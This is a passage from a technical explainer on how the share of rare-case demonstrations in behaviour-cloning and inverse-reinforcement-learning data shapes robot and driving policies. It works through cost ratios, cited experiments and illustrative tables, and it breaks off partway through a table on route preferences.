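Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to training. When they computed the noise removal directly from the demonstrations, without a trained network, both directions appeared about equally often. Another part of the explanation, according to *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), is that each recorded observation comes with only one action, so the network can memorise the pair without learning that another action was possible. The 25 per cent figure for the corridor robot therefore applies to an ideal copier. A real policy trained on the same recordings might stop at nearly every shadow or at hardly any, and nobody could get a probability from it to divide by 99.

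### The cost that a training share implies

Suppose instead that the robot always takes whichever action is more likely to be the demonstrated one. After half-and-half training, it stops at every shadow, because stopping was the demonstrated action for 89 per cent of the shadows in training, and it drives past the doors without one. On the ward, it therefore stops for a 7.5 per cent chance that someone is there. That can be sensible, depending on how bad it is to stop needlessly compared with failing to stop for someone.

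Let p be the true chance that someone is coming. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

p × (cost of a missed encounter) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop)

or, put another way, when the odds that someone is coming exceed the cost of a needless stop divided by the cost of a miss. The robot trained on half and half stops when the odds in the recordings exceed 1, which means that the odds on the ward exceed 1/99. Its behaviour is therefore the same as that of a robot with correct probabilities whose designer had decided that a missed encounter was 99 times as costly as a needless stop. For other shares, the implied cost ratio is [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − d) / d].

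Elkan derived the rule in the opposite direction, starting from the costs. If the right policy is to act whenever the probability exceeds p\*, but the learner acts only above 50 per cent, the rule multiplies the number of common examples by p\*/(1 − p\*). A cost ratio of 99 makes p\* equal to 1 per cent, so the 9,900 ordinary passes among 10,000 natural passes should count as 100, equal to the number of encounters.

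The table shows this calculation for the shadow example. Each pair of figures gives the numbers of missed encounters and needless stops in 10,000 passes on the ward, 100 of which include an encounter.

| Encounters' share of training | Implied cost of a miss, in needless stops | Robot takes the likelier action | Robot reproduces the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 missed, 0 needless | 94 missed, 94 needless |
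| 10% | 11 | 100 missed, 0 needless | 62 missed, 681 needless |
| 20% | 25 | 20 missed, 990 needless | 46 missed, 1,129 needless |
| 50% | 99 | 20 missed, 990 needless | 25 missed, 2,500 needless |
| 91% | 1,001 | 0 missed, 9,900 needless | 7 missed, 7,144 needless |

A robot that always takes the more likely action changes its behaviour in jumps. It begins stopping at shadows once encounters exceed 11 per cent of the training data, and at every door once they exceed 82 per cent. Between those points its behaviour stays the same. If the clue came in many grades, such as how dark the shadow is, there would be many smaller jumps. A robot that reproduces the frequencies in the training data changes its behaviour with every change in the share of encounters. At 50 per cent, it does worse on both counts than the robot that takes the more likely action.

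Earlier, a failure to stop was assumed to do as much harm as a thousand needless stops, and encounters accounted for about 91 per cent of the expected harm. If encounters also make up 91 per cent of the training examples, training builds in almost exactly that thousand-to-one cost ratio, and the robot stops at every door. This is right given the assumed costs, because 9,900 needless stops do less harm than 20 collisions plus 990 needless stops. If a hospital finds such a robot useless, either it does not really consider a miss as harmful as a thousand needless stops or the robot needs a better sensor.

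Oversampling can therefore be the correct choice, and the technician who staged encounters all afternoon may have come close to producing the right behaviour. But the ratio of 99 came from the mix of examples collected that afternoon and from how often people step out on the ward, which the technician may never have checked. The ratio also changes even when the robot does not. At night, when someone steps out on one pass in a thousand, the same policy behaves as if a miss were as bad as 999 needless stops.

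Elkan advises training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, when choosing the action. For the hospital robot, that would mean waiting for encounters to happen naturally. The technician could instead stage encounters in half the passes so that the robot sees enough of them, divide the odds by 99, and then apply the cost ratio the hospital has agreed on. This works if the policy gives usable probabilities. If it outputs only a speed or a movement, the mix of demonstrations may be the only control the teacher has, and it is worth working out the cost ratio that mix implies before recording.

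### When the policy is too simple

Even when the robot can see exactly which situation it is in, it may be unable to respond to each one differently. Parekh and colleagues analyse the simplest policy with this limitation, which multiplies the state s by a single adjustable number θ to get its average action. The teacher shows k kinds of behaviour, each in a separate region of the state space, and the teacher's average action in kind i is θᵢs. Both the robot's and the teacher's actions follow a bell curve around their averages.

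The loss then comes down to the squared gap between θs and θᵢs, averaged within each kind and weighted by the kind's share of the recorded moments, ρᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

Σᵢ ρᵢ mᵢ (θ − θᵢ) = 0

where mᵢ is the average of s² within kind i. If the states are scaled so that every mᵢ equals 1, the solution is

θ = ρ₁θ₁ + ρ₂θ₂ + … + ρₖθₖ

This is their Proposition 1: the learned parameter is the average of the teacher's parameters, weighted by share.

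Let s be the clear distance ahead of the corridor robot, suitably scaled, and let the robot's speed be θs. The technician drives at 0.5s in an empty corridor and at 0.1s near people. If people are present in half the recorded moments, the robot learns θ = 0.30, which makes it three times as fast as the technician near people and 40 per cent slower everywhere else. If they are present in 3 per cent of the moments, it learns 0.49, which is almost right for the empty corridor but nearly five times the technician's speed near people. Changing the share reduces the error in one situation only by increasing it in the other, so no share gives the right speed in both.

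This result depends on the scaling assumption. If the clear distance near people is typically half as long, mᵢ is a quarter as large there, and recordings split evenly between the two kinds of situation give θ = 0.42 instead of 0.30. This happens because long distances produce large errors, which weigh more in the average. Scaling each kind separately would restore the simple formula, but the robot would then have to identify which kind it was facing to apply the right scale, and if it could do that, it could use a different θ for each.

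Adding one parameter removes the averaging. If an input x equals 1 when a person is in view and 0 otherwise, and the speed is (θ + φx)s, then θ = 0.5 and φ = −0.4 reproduce the technician's behaviour in both situations. These remain the best values at any mix that includes both. A neural network has millions of such parameters, and its actions do not depend linearly on them, so averaging the weights of a network that stops with those of one that drives on would not give a network that goes at half speed. Proposition 1 explains what happens when one parameter must serve several situations, as in the simple Four Rooms model that Seo and colleagues tested, but it does not predict what a large network will do.

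For networks, Parekh and colleagues offer a bound instead. The total loss L is the sum of the terms ρᵢLᵢ, none of which can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total, and

Lᵢ ≤ L / ρᵢ

If the total loss is 0.01, the average loss within a kind of behaviour can be at most 0.02 when that kind makes up half the data, but up to 0.33 when it makes up 3 per cent. A low total can therefore hide poor performance on the rare case. These figures are upper limits, and the network may have learned the rare case best. If the total loss reaches zero, the limit is zero for every kind of behaviour in the training data. The limits apply only to that data, so a small training loss does not show that the robot will cope with a person it has never seen, or with the positions its own mistakes lead it into.

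### When there are few examples

With two recorded encounters, a robot may fail to stop simply because it has hardly seen any, however flexible its network and however clear its camera image. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the error on group i with the formula

errorᵢ ≈ σᵢ² nᵢ^(−p) + τᵢ² n^(−q) + δᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of examples from that group and n the number from all groups. The first term shrinks only with the group's own examples, the second with examples of any kind, and δᵢ never shrinks. The exponents p and q set how quickly more data help. If γᵢ is the group's frequency in deployment, the average error in deployment is lowest when the group's share of the training data is proportional to

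(γᵢ σᵢ²)^(1/(p+1))

The reason is diminishing returns. The robot learns much more from a third encounter than from a 199th ordinary pass, so replacing some ordinary passes with encounters lowers the overall error even though encounters are rare. If encounters make up 1 per cent of passes, σ² is the same for both groups and p = 1, the best share is about 9 per cent. The table shows the first term of the error for 200 demonstrations, with σ² set to 1.

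| Encounters, ordinary passes | Error in encounters | Error in ordinary passes | Average error on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 198 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 18, 182 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Going from the natural mix to half and half does not change the average error. The error in encounters falls to a fiftieth of what it was, and the error in ordinary passes roughly doubles. This average gives an error in an encounter the same weight as an error in an ordinary pass. If an error in an encounter counts 99 times as much, the same formula makes half and half the best mix.

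Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on photographs, book reviews and other records, none of them from robots. The formula followed the broad trends, but the exponents often differed between groups, and the formula for the best share does not allow for that. In a task with photographs of animals and vehicles, where p was about 0.5, they set the animals' frequency in use at 10 per cent. The average error rose sharply only when animals made up less than about 10 per cent of the training data or more than about 80 per cent. Between those limits, the average error changed little, though the errors on each group could still change considerably.

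For some problems, the natural mix is the wrong one to train on, however many examples it supplies. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some families of true-or-false rules can be learned from a suitable training distribution but not from the distribution on which the learner will be tested.

The way the teacher changes the share of rare cases also matters. Deleting ordinary passes until they are equal in number to the encounters throws away information. In Liu's most lopsided dataset, with 70 common examples for every rare one, this left about 50 examples to train on. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies rose from 0.008 to 0.395, whereas adding artificial rare examples raised it only to 0.019. Liu attributes the larger rise to the tiny training set, because another sample of the same size did just as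 badly. But that sample also had equal numbers of common and rare examples, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having little data from that of the changed base rate.

Repeating the rare recordings discards no data, but it adds no new examples. Parekh and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. They first used 21 demonstrations for each position, then cut one position to 9 and raised the others to 27 each. Whichever position they cut, success there fell significantly. The same happened in a second task, in which a light bulb signalled whether the arm should open a drawer or move a slider. They read these results as support for Proposition 1, but the cut reduced the number of different demonstrations as well as their share, and either could explain the drop.

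When they repeated the scarce demonstrations until the shares were equal, the arm did about as well as with the balanced set in four of the five behaviours. The share itself therefore seems to matter for a real network after limited training, even when the camera shows where the block is. The exception was the block on the right, where a switch often got in the arm's way. Showing the same nine demonstrations three times gave the network no new examples of how to get around the switch.

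## Deciding how many rare-case demonstrations to include

Calculating how many encounters to record would require knowing the base rates, the harm done by each kind of mistake and the reliability of every visual clue, and nobody knows all of these for a real ward. A technician can instead train the same policy on several mixes of ordinary and rare demonstrations and compare how the versions behave. The tests have to include ordinary situations as well as rare ones, because a robot that stopped at every door would get a perfect score on a test made up only of encounters.

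### Ten levels of driving difficulty

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues ran such a comparison at the driverless-car company Waymo, described in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022). They cut over 14,000 hours of recorded driving into more than 5 million ten-second segments. Most of the driving was uneventful. In a random subset, about half the segments had no other road users moving, and in another quarter, other road users were moving but were not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

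To find the difficult segments, the researchers trained a network on records from simulation tests of other planning software. The network learned to predict whether a planner would cause a collision or near miss in a given segment. It scored each segment between 0 and 1, and the researchers sorted the segments by score into ten buckets of equal size. The average score was 0.01 in the easiest bucket and 0.57 in the hardest. The scores rank segments by difficulty but are not probabilities of a crash, because the network trained on a much higher proportion of crashes than simulation normally produces.

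Bronstein and colleagues then trained the same driving policy on different mixes, most of them a tenth the size of the full dataset. One mix took segments at random, and another used only the hardest bucket. A third aimed for an even spread of scores. Going by the score ranges they give, 57 per cent of its samples came from the hardest bucket and 2 per cent from the easiest. A fourth began with equal shares from every bucket and shifted gradually towards the hard ones, until about 35 per cent came from the hardest bucket and about 1 per cent from the easiest. The hardest bucket's share of that mix averaged about 25 per cent over the whole of training.

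They trained each version ten times from different random seeds and tested it on 20,000 segments with the natural mix of difficulty. The policy drove the car in simulation while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. In the table, a failure is any segment in which the car hit another road user, left its route or left the road.

| Training mix | Collisions | Left the route | Distance covered, relative to the expert | Any failure |
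|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 1.34% | 81.1% | 3.28% |
| Hardest tenth only | 1.23% | 1.33% | 78.0% | 3.10% |
| Even spread of scores | 1.17% | 1.35% | 80.7% | 3.07% |
| Gradual shift to hard segments | 1.25% | 1.19% | 80.5% | 2.92% |
| Easiest tenth only | 4.15% | 1.14% | 81.9% | 5.91% |
| Hardest hundredth only | 1.39% | 1.53% | 79.4% | 3.66% |
| Hardest and easiest tenths | 1.28% | 1.18% | 80.0% | 2.94% |

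Training on all 5 million segments gave a failure rate of 3.33 per cent, no better than training on a random tenth of them. Most ordinary segments therefore added nothing new, and replacing them with harder ones did the policy little harm. Even the policy trained only on the hardest tenth had about 246 collisions in 20,000 segments, compared with 300 for the policy trained on the random tenth.

The gradual mix had the lowest failure rate, but its lead over the other two oversampled mixes is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. Its lead over the random tenth, 0.36 percentage points, is about twice the standard error. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for oversampling hard segments than for any particular mix.

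These totals hide a trade-off between hard and easy test segments. On the hardest tenth and the hardest hundredth, the hardest-only and even-spread versions had far fewer collisions and failures than the random or gradual versions. On the easiest tenth, and on segments between the 30th and 40th percentiles of difficulty, they did no better than the random version, and sometimes worse. They were especially bad at keeping to the route and staying on the road. The gradual version gained less on the hardest segments but still did well on the easy ones. Combining the hardest and easiest buckets also restored performance on easy segments, although that version had twice as much data.

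The oversampled versions also covered less distance. Bronstein and colleagues tested the policies in scenes where at least eight of the other cars could react to them. The even-spread version failed in 2.13 per cent of these scenes and the random version in 3.05 per cent. But the even-spread version covered only 75.5 per cent of the expert's distance, compared with 84.6 per cent for the random version, a difference that collision counts alone would not have shown. The researchers do not know why this happened, but the even-spread version could be too cautious.

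They also tried choosing the buckets according to the policy's current errors. With a strong setting, this reduced collisions to 1.06 per cent and failures to 2.88 per cent. They then repeated the runs with a correction that multiplied each example's loss by its natural frequency divided by its sampling frequency. Collisions rose to 1.99 per cent and failures to 3.93 per cent, both worse than with the random tenth. In these corrected runs, the hardest bucket supplied at least three-quarters of the samples, so the few easy segments left had very large weights. Oversampling had helped by giving hard segments extra weight in the loss, and the correction removed that extra weight.

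### The same comparison with plain cloning

Bronstein and colleagues trained their policy partly by behaviour cloning and partly by an adversarial method, in which a second network learns to tell the policy's simulated driving from the expert's, and the policy learns to make the two harder to tell apart. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) also tested plain behaviour cloning, on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, and used the same kind of difficulty score. The table gives the percentage of segments in which the cloned policy hit something or left the road.

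| Training data | Hardest 1% of segments | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (6.4 million segments) | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 |
| Hardest 10% (400,000) | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 |
| Hardest 1% (40,000) | 7.66 | 7.84 | 6.63 | 6.85 |

Training on the hardest tenth gave the best result in every column, but it probably made the policy drive worse in easy conditions. This policy failed more often over all segments (3.64 per cent) than over the hardest half (2.71 per cent), so it must have done worse on the easier half. If the two test sets are comparable, it failed on about 4.6 per cent of the easier half, compared with about 3.6 per cent for the policy trained on everything. The same calculation for the adversarial method gives a rise from about 1.6 to 2.7 per cent, so that method probably got worse in easy conditions too. These figures are rough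 because each version had three training runs and the test sets were drawn separately.

The policy trained on the hardest hundredth did worse than the one trained on the hardest tenth, even when tested on the hardest hundredth. It had only a tenth as many examples, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the mix of examples and how much from the smaller dataset. Lu and colleagues also combined cloning with reinforcement learning, which penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The combined method was much less sensitive to the choice of data. Its failure rate over all segments was 2.81 per cent after training on the hardest tenth and 3.38 per cent after training on the hardest hundredth. It learned from the penalties what to avoid in situations with few demonstrations.

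### What one room costs the others

When Seo and colleagues (probably 2024, judging by the paper's references) raised one room's share of the data from 8.9 to 40 per cent in their Four Rooms experiment, the cloned policy was nearly perfect in that room but made mistakes in the others. They report no run on the original mix, so we can't tell directly how much of this the change in mix caused. The nearest substitutes are their runs that raised each of the other rooms to 40 per cent in turn. The Room 1 run is closest to the original mix, because that room already supplied 34.2 per cent of the data.

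| Room raised to 40% | Its original share | Moves that differed from the expert's | Average score | Score in the worst quarter of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 34.2% | 8.7% | 90.8 | 63.4 |
| Room 2 | 29.1% | 10.8% | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| Room 4 | 27.8% | 9.3% | 90.9 | 64.0 |
| Room 3 | 8.9% | 13.9% | 88.5 | 55.3 |

The policy made about five percentage points more wrong moves with the large change in Room 3 than with the small one in Room 1. Its scores were also worse with the large change, but the gaps are within about one and a half standard errors. The policy failed in the other rooms because the extra examples pulled the simple model's fit towards Room 3. It had seen those rooms, since Seo and colleagues put at least one example of every cell into each dataset.

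They also trained neural networks by behaviour cloning to control three simulated walking and running robots. For each robot, they divided the expert's states into those near a central point and those further away, then gave the near group 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the data. The scores, on a scale where the expert gets 100, were:

| Simulated robot | 10% near | 50% near | 90% near |
|---|---|---|---|
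| One-legged hopper | 24.7 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Two-legged walker | 18.9 | 22.9 | 30.4 |
| Running "half-cheetah" | 49.3 | 38.0 | 15.5 |

Each robot did best at a different share. Each figure comes from five runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the half-cheetah's fall from 49.3 to 15.5 is far too large to be. A share that works for one robot is therefore a poor guide for another, even when the networks and learning method are the same.

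### A car detector that lost nothing

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, found a case where adding hard examples did no measurable harm. They trained a network to draw boxes around cars in pictures from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network was weak on pictures in which one car partly hid another. They generated as many of these pictures as they needed with *Scenic*, a programming language for describing such scenes.

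Researchers replaced 250 (5 per cent) of the 5,000 ordinary pictures used to train a car-detection network with pictures of overlapping cars. On overlapping cars, precision, the fraction of the network's boxes that were correct, rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent. Recall, the fraction of cars it found, rose from 65.7 to 67.3 per cent. On ordinary pictures, precision went from 72.9 to 73.1 per cent and recall from 37.1 to 37.0 per cent. These are averages over eight training runs, each with a different random choice of pictures to replace.

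Fremont and colleagues also tried larger shares of rare cases, which helps test whether performance on ordinary pictures held up only because the first share was small. This time they used 1,000 pictures of two cars and varied the share in which the cars overlapped heavily.

| Share of overlapping pictures | Recall, overlapping | Recall, ordinary | Precision, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 82.1% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
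| 10% | 86.9% | 96.2% | 95.3% |
| 20% | 89.7% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| 30% | 90.1% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

The first 10 per cent added nearly five points of recall on overlapping cars, but the last 10 per cent added less than half a point. Ordinary performance stayed about the same throughout, so a share of up to 30 per cent was not a problem for this network. The experiment did not test shares close to the 57 per cent in the Waymo even-spread mix.

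Replacing some ordinary training pictures can even improve performance on ordinary test pictures. In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues examined a picture in which the network had mistaken one car for three, and concluded that cars close to the camera were part of the problem. When they replaced a tenth of the general training set with pictures of close cars, precision on the general test set rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, while recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent.

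Several differences probably explain why the detector avoided the losses that appeared in driving and in Four Rooms. One is that the picture nearly always determines the right answer. Correct boxes around half-hidden cars and fully visible cars do not conflict, and both teach the network what cars look like. The technician's staged encounters, however, can conflict with ordinary passes, as they do at half-open doors.

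The detector also does not act, so its mistakes do not compound as a driving policy's do. Compounding may be why the Waymo policy trained only on the hardest examples had trouble staying on the route and the road, which requires many small corrections in succession.

None of these experiments varied the amount of rare-case data, the ambiguity and the feedback from actions separately, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess. If it is right, the technician can include quite a lot of difficult pictures when training the part of the robot that recognises people, but needs to be more careful with the part that decides when to stop. Even for recognising people, pictures with and without people should stay in sensible proportion.

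### How far repetition can go

When new hard examples are unavailable, a developer can repeat the old ones. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CW-ERM*, tested how much repetition helps, using plain behaviour cloning and 180 hours of driving data. They trained a policy and let it drive through its own training scenes in simulation. They then repeated the scenes in which it failed by a fixed factor in the data and trained a new policy. Side collisions fell as the factor rose to 50, but increased again beyond that.

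A factor of 50 means different things in different datasets. If the failed scenes make up a fraction f of the original data and each appears w times, their new share is

share = w f / (w f + 1 − f)

With w = 50, scenes that made up 1 per cent of the data rise to 34 per cent, but scenes that made up 0.1 per cent rise to only 5 per cent. A technician who reads about a useful factor should therefore convert it into a share before copying it.

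The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the final test, repeating the side-collision scenes reduced side collisions from 55 (95 per cent interval 42 to 72) to 47 (35 to 63), and the two intervals overlap. Kumar and colleagues had already achieved a much larger reduction, from 97 to 55, by randomly shifting the car's position, heading and speed in some of the training examples. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, these changes gave the policy examples of awkward positions.

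*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) also reports an upper limit. Its method ranks N scenes by a surprise score, which measures how interactive each scene is, and gives the scene with rank r the sampling weight

w = exp(−r / (τN))

A small τ concentrates training on the most surprising scenes, and a very large one restores the natural mix. The trained planners did better on all four measures when τ was between 0.5 and 5. Below 0.5, they overfitted a handful of difficult scenes and their results got worse. The most surprising tenth of scenes supplies about 11 per cent of the samples at τ = 5 and about 21 per cent at τ = 0.5, so within the useful range these scenes had at most about twice their natural share.

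That is far below the shares that reduced failures at Waymo. The number of different examples may account for much of the gap. Waymo's hardest bucket held about half a million different segments, so a policy could train on it heavily without repeating the same few scenes. By contrast, *FlowDrive* (2025) describes how a million training scenes from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, might include about 350,000 stationary scenes and only one lane change of a particular type. Giving both types equal shares would mean showing that one lane change as often as all the stationary scenes combined, so the policy could memorise it and learn very little about changing lanes.

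Mirkhani, Khamidehi and Rezaee (2024), in *Augmenting Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios while Preserving Similarity to Expert Trajectories*, compared oversampling with creating new examples for congested motorway traffic. They grouped similar manoeuvres and chose the rare groups involving lane changes, braking and acceleration. To make a new example, they took two recordings from the same group, then rotated and stretched the path of one so that it began and ended where the other did. They discarded any new path that would have caused a collision.

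The policy trained on the unchanged data completed 23.4 per cent of the test scenarios. The new paths raised this to 31.0 per cent, but standard oversampling of the same groups lowered it to 12.1 per cent and raised the collision rate from 75.4 to 86.5 per cent. Oversampling can therefore make a policy worse at the hard situations it was meant to help with. The experiment did not test ordinary driving, because the researchers picked only difficult scenarios by hand.

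Similar doubts have reached robot arms. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) tested oversampling on a set of simulated manipulation tasks, some with many demonstrations and some with few. If task j has nⱼ demonstrations, its probability of supplying the next training example was

pⱼ = nⱼ^q / Σᵢ nᵢ^q

Each task's share of the training examples can be set in proportion to its number of demonstrations raised to a power q. Setting q = 1 keeps the natural mix, and q = 0 gives every task the same share. At q = 0.5, a task with a hundred times as many demonstrations as another supplies only ten times as many training examples. The robot succeeded in 26.5 per cent of trials with the natural mix and in 25.1 per cent with q at either 0.75 or 0.5. Repeating the same few demonstrations more often did not help the robot learn the rare tasks.

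### Which examples count as rare

The result of oversampling also depends on how the developer groups the examples. A car slows down in much the same way for a red light as for a crash ahead, so a program that groups recordings by the car's movement alone will put the two together. The crash then counts as a common case and gets no extra weight.

*CAPS* (Mirkhani, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a grouping method that takes the surroundings into account. A network compresses each recorded moment, including nearby vehicles and the map, into one of 64 codes. Training then samples each moment with a weight inversely proportional to its code's frequency. The paper compares this method with simpler groupings on 220 short scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the policy received an exact description of the scene instead of camera images. The driving score deducts points for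 collisions and other violations.

| How training sampled the data | Driving score | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 62.3 | 54.2% |
| Balanced by start and end points of the path | 59.6 | 48.2% |
| Balanced by the whole three-second path | 62.6 | 51.8% |
| More weight on examples with high loss | 61.2 | 50.3% |
| Balanced by path and surroundings | 68.9 | 57.0% |

Two of the groupings gave lower driving scores than no balancing, and only the one that included the surroundings improved on both measures. Its lead in completed scenarios was about six out of 220, which could be luck. When the policy worked from camera images, the lead was about ten, and balancing by start and end points again did worse than no balancing. Most of the scenarios were challenging, and there was no separate test of ordinary driving, so worse performance there could have gone unnoticed.

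For the hospital robot, "the robot slowed down" would be a poor category because it would include sharp corners, parked beds and encounters with people. A technician who balanced the data by speed might add many examples of corners but very few of people.

### The first few examples

Going from no examples of a situation to a few can matter much more than any later increase. *EgoRecovery* (2026) describes robot tasks that began from positions where something had gone wrong. With 50 ordinary demonstrations, the robot never recovered, and adding 300 ordinary demonstrations by people without the robot did not change this. Adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery raised the success rate to 52.5 per cent. The best version also learned from 300 human demonstrations of recovery and succeeded 85 per cent of the time. It also had the highest success rate from normal starting positions, at 80 per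 cent, although half of its robot demonstrations were recoveries.

Extra examples can help less as training continues. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a robotics competition, reports that recovery examples raised success at turning on a radio from about 50 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent. But as the main training run went on, the policy closed most of that gap without them. Its developers concluded that recovery examples were probably most useful for models that had not yet trained enough. A technician who chooses the share of recovery examples by testing half-trained policies may therefore get a share that is wrong for the finished policy.

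### Raising the share in steps

A technician can find a suitable share of encounters for a new robot by experiment, but can't simply copy a published one. The technician starts from the natural mix and raises the share in steps, perhaps doubling it each time. At each step, the technician trains a policy, tests it separately on ordinary passes and on encounters, and plots the two failure rates.

The extra encounters should be new recordings where possible, with different people, doors and distances. It also helps to keep all the ordinary recordings, so that if ordinary performance gets worse, a loss of ordinary examples can't be the cause.

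These figures are invented to show the calculation. The technician keeps 200 ordinary recordings throughout and adds recordings of encounters in steps. The table gives the test results per 10,000 passes on the ward, 100 of which include an encounter. The last column shows how many extra needless stops each step adds for every missed encounter it prevents.

| Encounters recorded | Share of recordings | Missed encounters | Needless stops | Extra needless stops per miss avoided |
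|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 40 | 20 | – |
| 11 | 5% | 18 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 10% | 9 | 50 | 2 |
| 50 | 20% | 5 | 149 | 25 |
| 133 | 40% | 3 | 594 | 223 |
| 800 | 80% | 2.5 | 2,475 | 3,760 |

The technician should keep raising the share of rare-case demonstrations as long as the number in the last column is smaller than the number of needless stops the hospital considers as bad as one miss. If the hospital's number is 1,000, the step to 40 per cent is worth taking and the step to 80 per cent is not. If it is 100, the technician should stop at 20 per cent. A hospital that has never set this number can work backwards from the share its technician chose. A technician who settles on 40 per cent has accepted 223 needless stops to avoid one miss.

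The steps are coarse, and a policy can change its behaviour abruptly between two of them. If needless stops jump from 149 to 594, it makes sense to try 30 per cent as well and to look at where the new stops occur. If nearly all of them are at half-open doors, recording more half-open doors with nobody behind them may prevent most of these stops. The technician can then raise the share of encounters further than the first results would have allowed.

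The main difficulty is that results vary by chance between training runs. In the Waymo experiment, the standard error of the random version's collision rate was 0.09 percentage points over ten runs. Individual runs must therefore have typically differed from their average by about 0.28 points, which is more than the 0.25 points that the gradual mix gained. Training each version only once could easily have given the opposite result, so the technician should train several policies at each share and compare their averages.

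The tests also need to be large. Distinguishing a miss rate of 5 per cent from one of 3 per cent by two standard errors takes about 770 test encounters at each share. That many is feasible in a simulator, but probably not with a colleague staging each encounter in a corridor. If the results for two neighbouring shares are too close to separate, the sensible choice is the one with fewer needless stops and fewer hours of staging, unless a miss is so harmful that even a small possible reduction in misses justifies the extra stops and staging.

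## Teaching a preference that applies only in some situations

Suppose a porter steers the linen robot to the laundry. The short route is usually best, but the porter takes a longer one whenever a trolley of glass sample tubes is on the short route. That happens on 5 per cent of trips. The porter thinks these are the trips worth teaching, so 40 of the 50 demonstrations include a glass trolley. The robot ought to learn that the detour depends on the glass, but it could easily learn that the long route is better in general.

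Behaviour cloning can average the two responses when the policy is too simple to separate them. Inverse reinforcement learning is less prone to this because it estimates what the porter values instead of copying how often the porter does each thing. But this doesn't help if the robot cannot represent the glass.

### Inferring values from a choice of route

The usual approach gives each path ξ a score, θ·Φ(ξ). Φ(ξ) is a list of features, such as the path's length and its closest distance to a person, and θ is a list of weights that sets how much each feature counts. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describe a common model of the teacher as noisily rational. It has the same form as the model that Ho and colleagues used for a person who is only doing the task, but it scores whole paths instead of single actions. For a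 given scene c, the model is

P(ξ | c, θ) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ, c)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′, c))

The sum runs over all the paths possible in that scene. A teacher with a larger β makes fewer poor choices. If β is 1 and one of two routes scores 2 points more than the other, the teacher takes the better route 88 per cent of the time.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the weights that make the demonstrations likely. If q(c) is the probability that the teacher chooses to demonstrate scene c, the probability of all the demonstrations is

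q(c₁) P(ξ₁ | c₁, θ) × q(c₂) P(ξ₂ | c₂, θ) × …

The q terms don't involve θ, so they cancel when the robot compares one set of weights with another. The porter can therefore show glass 16 times as often as it occurs without biasing the estimate, provided the rest of the model is right. The extra demonstrations give the robot more evidence about glass than about other things. But the porter's choice of scenes may well depend on θ, since people demonstrate what they care about. A robot that ignores this misses some evidence about θ but isn't misled. A scene with only one possible route gives no evidence about the weights, because the fraction is 1 whatever they are.

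Some methods instead look for behaviour whose average features match the average over all the demonstrations. This works if the robot computes its own average over the same scenes. If it uses the ward's natural mix, the choice of demonstration scenes matters a great deal. In the porter's demonstrations, the robot takes the long route 80 per cent of the time, always because of glass. On the ward, no policy can take the long route because of glass more than 5 per cent of the time. The closest match, measured by squared distance, still takes the long route on 80 per cent of trips, including 79 per cent of those without glass. The robot makes this mistake even though it can recognise glass.

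A simplified formula can cause similar trouble. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduce a method called DemPref and give the probability of the weights after n demonstrations as proportional to

exp(β θ·(Φ(ξ₁) + Φ(ξ₂) + … + Φ(ξₙ)))

The simplified formula has no denominator, so it doesn't compare a path with the alternatives in its scene. Suppose the paths through a wide hall pass an obstacle at either 4 or 5 metres, and the teacher takes the closer one. Under the full likelihood, this choice is slight evidence against a wish to keep away from obstacles, but the simplified formula treats the 4 metres as evidence for it. Demonstrating in more wide halls therefore makes the robot more cautious.

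### When the robot has no feature for the glass

Now suppose the robot uses the full likelihood but its only feature is whether it took the long route. It can see a trolley, but not what is on it. Its reward has a single weight θ for the long route, and with β set to 1 the probability that the porter takes that route is

P(long) = exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ))

The best fit makes this probability equal to the long route's share of the demonstrations. That share is 80 per cent in the porter's demonstrations, so θ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the porter had recorded the natural mix, the share would be 5 per cent and θ would be ln(1/19), or about −2.94. The denominator is still there, but it can't stop the mix of demonstrations from changing θ, because the robot can't tell scenes with glass from scenes without it.

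A planner that picks the path with the highest reward looks only at the sign of θ. It takes the long route every time if θ is positive and never if θ is negative. For 1,000 deliveries, 50 of them with glass on the short route, the results are:

| Glass in the demonstrations | Robot can represent glass | Weight for the long route | Needless detours | Trips past glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | −2.94 | 0 | 50 |
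| 80% | No | 1.39 | 950 | 0 |
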